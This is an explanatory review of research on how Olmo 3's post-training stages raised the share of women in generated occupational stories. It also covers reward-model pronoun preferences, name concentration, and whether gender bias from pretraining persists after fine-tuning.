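Post-training can make two assistants write about women and men at different rates even if their base models behave identically. A difference between released assistants may therefore come from post-training rather than from their pretraining text, architecture or tokenizers. Chen and colleagues found that ten assistants over-represented women in occupational stories, and suggested that developers' deliberate efforts to counter stereotypes might be responsible. They tested only finished assistants, so they couldn't check at what stage of training the over-representation appeared.

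Post-training usually combines instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on example answers), preference optimization on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, as it did for Olmo 3. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Four versions of Olmo 3

Gadhia and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 as a base model and after each of these stages. They asked for narratives of up to 300 words about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree, and did not specify the person's gender. They collected 20 narratives for each combination of the 30 profiles, four versions of the model and four temperatures, for a total of 9,600. Another language model labelled each person as male, female or neither. On a further 9,600 narratives whose prompts stated a gender, its labels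 were correct 90.5% of the time and were the opposite gender 5.5% of the time.

They left out narratives without a gender and fitted a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b_{\text{stage}}+c_{\text{job}}+d_{\text{degree}}+e\cdot\text{temperature},$$

where *p* is the probability that the person is a woman. The last column below shows what each result would mean for a job in which women made up half of the base model's characters.

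| Latest training stage | Odds of a woman, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Women's share, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| Preference optimization | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

All three versions clearly differ from the base model. The further rises after instruction tuning are less certain, because the intervals are wide and the study covers only one model.

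Male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters. With all four versions combined, the odds that a character was a woman were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.016 times as high for mechanics and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If 90% of the artists were women, about 5% of the carpenters would be. These ratios show that the stereotype gap was very large on average, but not whether post-training widened or narrowed it, because the regression assumes that each training stage has the same effect for every job.

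Temperature mattered more than it had in the earlier OLMo study. In the regression, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplied the estimated odds of generating a woman by about 2.6, nearly as much as all of post-training did. This makes sense if most of the jobs already had a female majority among the generated people, since a low temperature makes the most likely option even more likely. A university degree in the profile also doubled the odds.

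The base model already leaned towards women. Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15 occupations from 84 candidates, and in nearly all 84 the base model generated a higher share of women than US labor statistics report. Post-training widened the excess in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Some comparisons are rough because the researchers had to use figures for miscellaneous managers to represent entrepreneurs, and figures for the whole education sector to represent teachers.

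Post-training also changed how the model described people whose gender the prompt stated. In the base model, narratives about the same profile varied slightly more in content when the person was a woman than when he was a man, by 0.23 standard deviations. Every stage of post-training made the narratives about men considerably more varied but added little variety to those about women. After reinforcement learning, the narratives about men were about 0.5 standard deviations more varied. A model can therefore write about more women while telling a narrower range of stories about them than about men.

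### A different prompt for the base model

Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a text to continue. The text began "I am thinking of someone who is a nurse", introduced a personal narrative, and ended with the first words of the story, "The nurse is". They instructed the tuned versions to write a narrative but did not specify its opening words.

This difference in prompts confounds the comparison between the base model and the instruction-tuned one. The base model's story must begin with "The nurse is", which delays any name or pronoun, while a tuned model can introduce a named woman in its first sentence. The two openings could produce different gender shares even if instruction tuning had not changed how the model associates nurses with a gender. On the log scale, nearly three quarters of the total increase in the odds occurred between the base model and the instruction-tuned one.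 The three tuned versions shared a prompt, and the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36 between the first and the last. Testing the tuned models on the base model's prompt as well would show how much of the larger increase comes from the wording.

Both prompts also told the model to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity". Gao and Kreiss found that such cues make *he* less likely relative to *she*, so mentioning gender may have raised women's share in all four versions, including the base model. It could explain the differences between versions only if tuned models react to it more strongly. It could also help explain why this base model leaned towards women, while the base model in the earlier OLMo study, which continued plain sentences about workers, leaned towards men.

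### What the instruction data can explain

Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause of the shift in the 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data. They counted 7.7% more female words, such as *she*, *mother* and *queen*, than male ones (2,412,130 versus 2,239,724). But for most of the 15 jobs, the software they used labelled more of the people mentioned as male than as female. They conclude that neither pattern explains the shift.

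Although small, the 7.7% surplus of female words could explain a doubling of the odds, because the relevant quantity is the change from the pretraining text. If that text had two male words for every female one, moving to 1.08 female words per male one would multiply the female-to-male ratio by 2.15, close to the measured 2.31. However, a model that had learned a two-to-one male lean should not have favoured women before instruction tuning. Settling the question would require a matching count for the pretraining data.

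The result for occupations has a more serious limitation. The researchers labelled only the users' messages, whereas instruction tuning normally trains a model to write the answers. If a user asked for a story about an engineer without mentioning gender, and the example answer was about a woman called Elena, the audit would not record her. The word count would also miss her name, because the list of gendered words contains no first names.

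The audit also covered only part of the fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct model from a version of Olmo 3 that they had already fine-tuned on about 2.3 million other examples to reason step by step. Most of those examples concern mathematics and code, but more than 80,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Even a complete count could be misleading, because some training documents influence a model's stories more than others. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why language models so often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, only about 3,053 (under 4%) contained any of 11 unusual words typical of such stories, yet these had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. A small set of stories about women could likewise affect a model's characters without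 changing the totals much.

### Names, borrowed answers and preference pairs

Post-training could also change characters' gender by changing which names the model uses most. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models. When they simply asked for stories, two characters chosen at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, so a model's most common name must typically belong to at least 7% of its characters. The paper cites research that attributes this loss of variety mainly to post-training.

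Several of the favourite names are feminine. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) lists Elara Voss as the default character of OpenAI's GPT models and Elena Vasquez, who often appears with a man called Marcus Chen, as the default character of Anthropic's Claude. If post-training taught Olmo 3 to begin stories with a name like Elena, women's share would rise without any change in what the model had learned about jobs. But the model can't be using such names equally often in every job. If it called 20% of the characters in each job Elena, at least 20% of its carpenters would be women, which is hard to reconcile with the very low odds of its carpenters being women. Counting the names at each training stage would be a simple test of this explanation, but Gadhia and colleagues don't report such a count.

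Models can pick up names and other patterns from text generated by other models. Many of the example answers used to train Olmo 3 came from other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, for the reasoning data, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. If those models tended to write about women, Olmo 3 would have learned to do the same. The tendency would then come from another model's training, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

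The preference data could add a gender bias that nobody intended. For many of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues used an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as the better one and an answer from the 0.6-billion-parameter version as the worse. Suppose the large model makes 60% of its characters women and the small one 50%. Among pairs in which the two characters differ in gender, the preferred answer would then be about a woman 60% of the time. Training on these pairs would favour female characters, even though the developers had selected the answers for quality alone.

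Reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. About 29% of the prompts at this stage were general chat, and another language model graded the answers to them, although Gadhia and colleagues describe the stage as training on tasks with automatically verifiable rewards. If that grader favored one gender, it could influence Olmo 3, but none of these studies measured whether it had such a preference.

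### Whether reward models favour a pronoun

Many developers train a separate reward model to score answers. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_x},$$

where π is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward, λ sets how strongly training follows the reward, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers that differ only in the pronoun, training therefore multiplies the odds of *she* by $e^{\lambda(r_{\text{she}}-r_{\text{he}})}$. A weighted reward difference of 0.31 would be enough to produce the 1.36-fold rise between Olmo 3's first and last tuned versions. If the difference were the same for every job, women's share would rise while the stereotype gap in log-odds stayed the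 same. Olmo 3's developers dropped the penalty, so a consistent preference in its grader could have pushed the model further than the formula implies.

Some reward models prefer masculine pronouns and others prefer feminine ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) used reward models to score the feminine and masculine versions of 240 Winogender sentences. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model preferred the feminine version in about 27% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B preferred it in about 65%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models tested, six leaned masculine, four leaned feminine and six had no clear preference.

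The same models differed less on stereotypes. On StereoSet's gender items, 12 of the 16 significantly preferred the stereotyped sentence and none significantly preferred the anti-stereotyped one. ArmoRM-8B had almost no overall preference between *she* and *he* but preferred the gender stereotype in about two thirds of pairs. Training with such a reward model might leave the overall share of women among generated people unchanged while making more of the nurses women and more of the carpenters men.

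These scores also depend on the wording of the test. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, 9% to 32% of the five main models' Winogender decisions changed, and Skywork's male lean shrank by more than half on the log-odds scale. They counted how often a model preferred each pronoun, whereas the formula depends on the size of the preference. They also didn't train a language model with these rewards, so the results show a possible mechanism, not a measured effect on stories.

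Another bias in reward models, towards male prompts, may affect training less than it seems. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a reward model scored an identical answer higher for a male prompt than for a female one in 73.8% of comparisons. The difference averaged about 0.24 points. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Olmo 3's developers adapted, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. The paper also found evidence of a preference for answers tailored to the gender in the prompt, and that preference could affect training.

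A reward model can inherit preferences from the pretrained model it is built on, as well as learn them from preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found matching differences in the pretrained models' own probabilities and reproduced the effect by training new reward models under controlled conditions. They didn't test pronouns, but a gender preference could presumably persist in the same way. A change that appears during post-training may therefore come from the text used to pretrain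 the reward model.

### Whether bias from pretraining carries over

Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting evidence on whether later training overwrites everything a model learned about gender in pretraining. If it did, the composition of the pretraining text would matter little to users.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed the encoder RoBERTa before fine-tuning it to identify people's occupations from online biographies. They fine-tuned it on more than 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed. In one version, they first removed gender directions from the word representations. This reduced the model's preference for stereotyped pronouns but hardly changed the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon correctly if the original biography used *he*. Even a network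 without any pretraining developed a very similar pattern of errors across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

The fine-tuning biographies explained the errors better. The classifier recognized women better in occupations where a larger share of the biographies had originally used *she*. But balancing the number of women and men in each occupation barely changed the pretrained classifier's errors. The proportion of women was probably a proxy for other features of the text, such as the words people use to describe female and male surgeons. This is another reason not to rely on simple counts when auditing instruction data.

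*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias persists when a user only writes a prompt. The study measured how four instruction-tuned decoders linked pronouns to 40 occupations in WinoBias, first from the models' probabilities and then from their answers to multiple-choice questions. The occupational biases in the two settings correlated at 0.94 or higher for every model. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher with up to 100 worked examples added to the prompt. A prompt stating that everyone in an occupation belonged to the less expected gender reversed the pattern in three of the models but not in Falcon 40B, where the correlation was still 0.87.

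Differences between the experiments largely explain why their results seem to conflict. Steed and colleagues adjusted the network's weights on a large labelled dataset that could teach the disparities from scratch. Sivakumar and colleagues kept the weights fixed, so it is unsurprising that the same network made similar associations when they phrased the task differently. Steed and colleagues also deliberately changed the initial bias and measured it differently from the later errors, while Sivakumar and colleagues used one measure throughout and reported a correlation without claiming a cause.

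A correlation can also stay high while the amount of bias falls. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias was 22.0% when measured from probabilities and 9.9% when the model answered questions without examples.

Post-training an assistant falls between these two cases because it changes the weights but the model still writes text. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B, while the occupational patterns before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 and 0.98, respectively. This agrees with the Olmo 3 study, in which male-dominated jobs still had the lowest shares of women, although women's overall share increased. WinoBias can't measure that overall share.

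Neither result shows how much of the remaining stereotype comes from the pretraining text, since the post-training data could contain the same stereotypes. Researchers could measure this by applying the same post-training to a base model and to a copy retrained on text with swapped pronouns, then comparing their stories.
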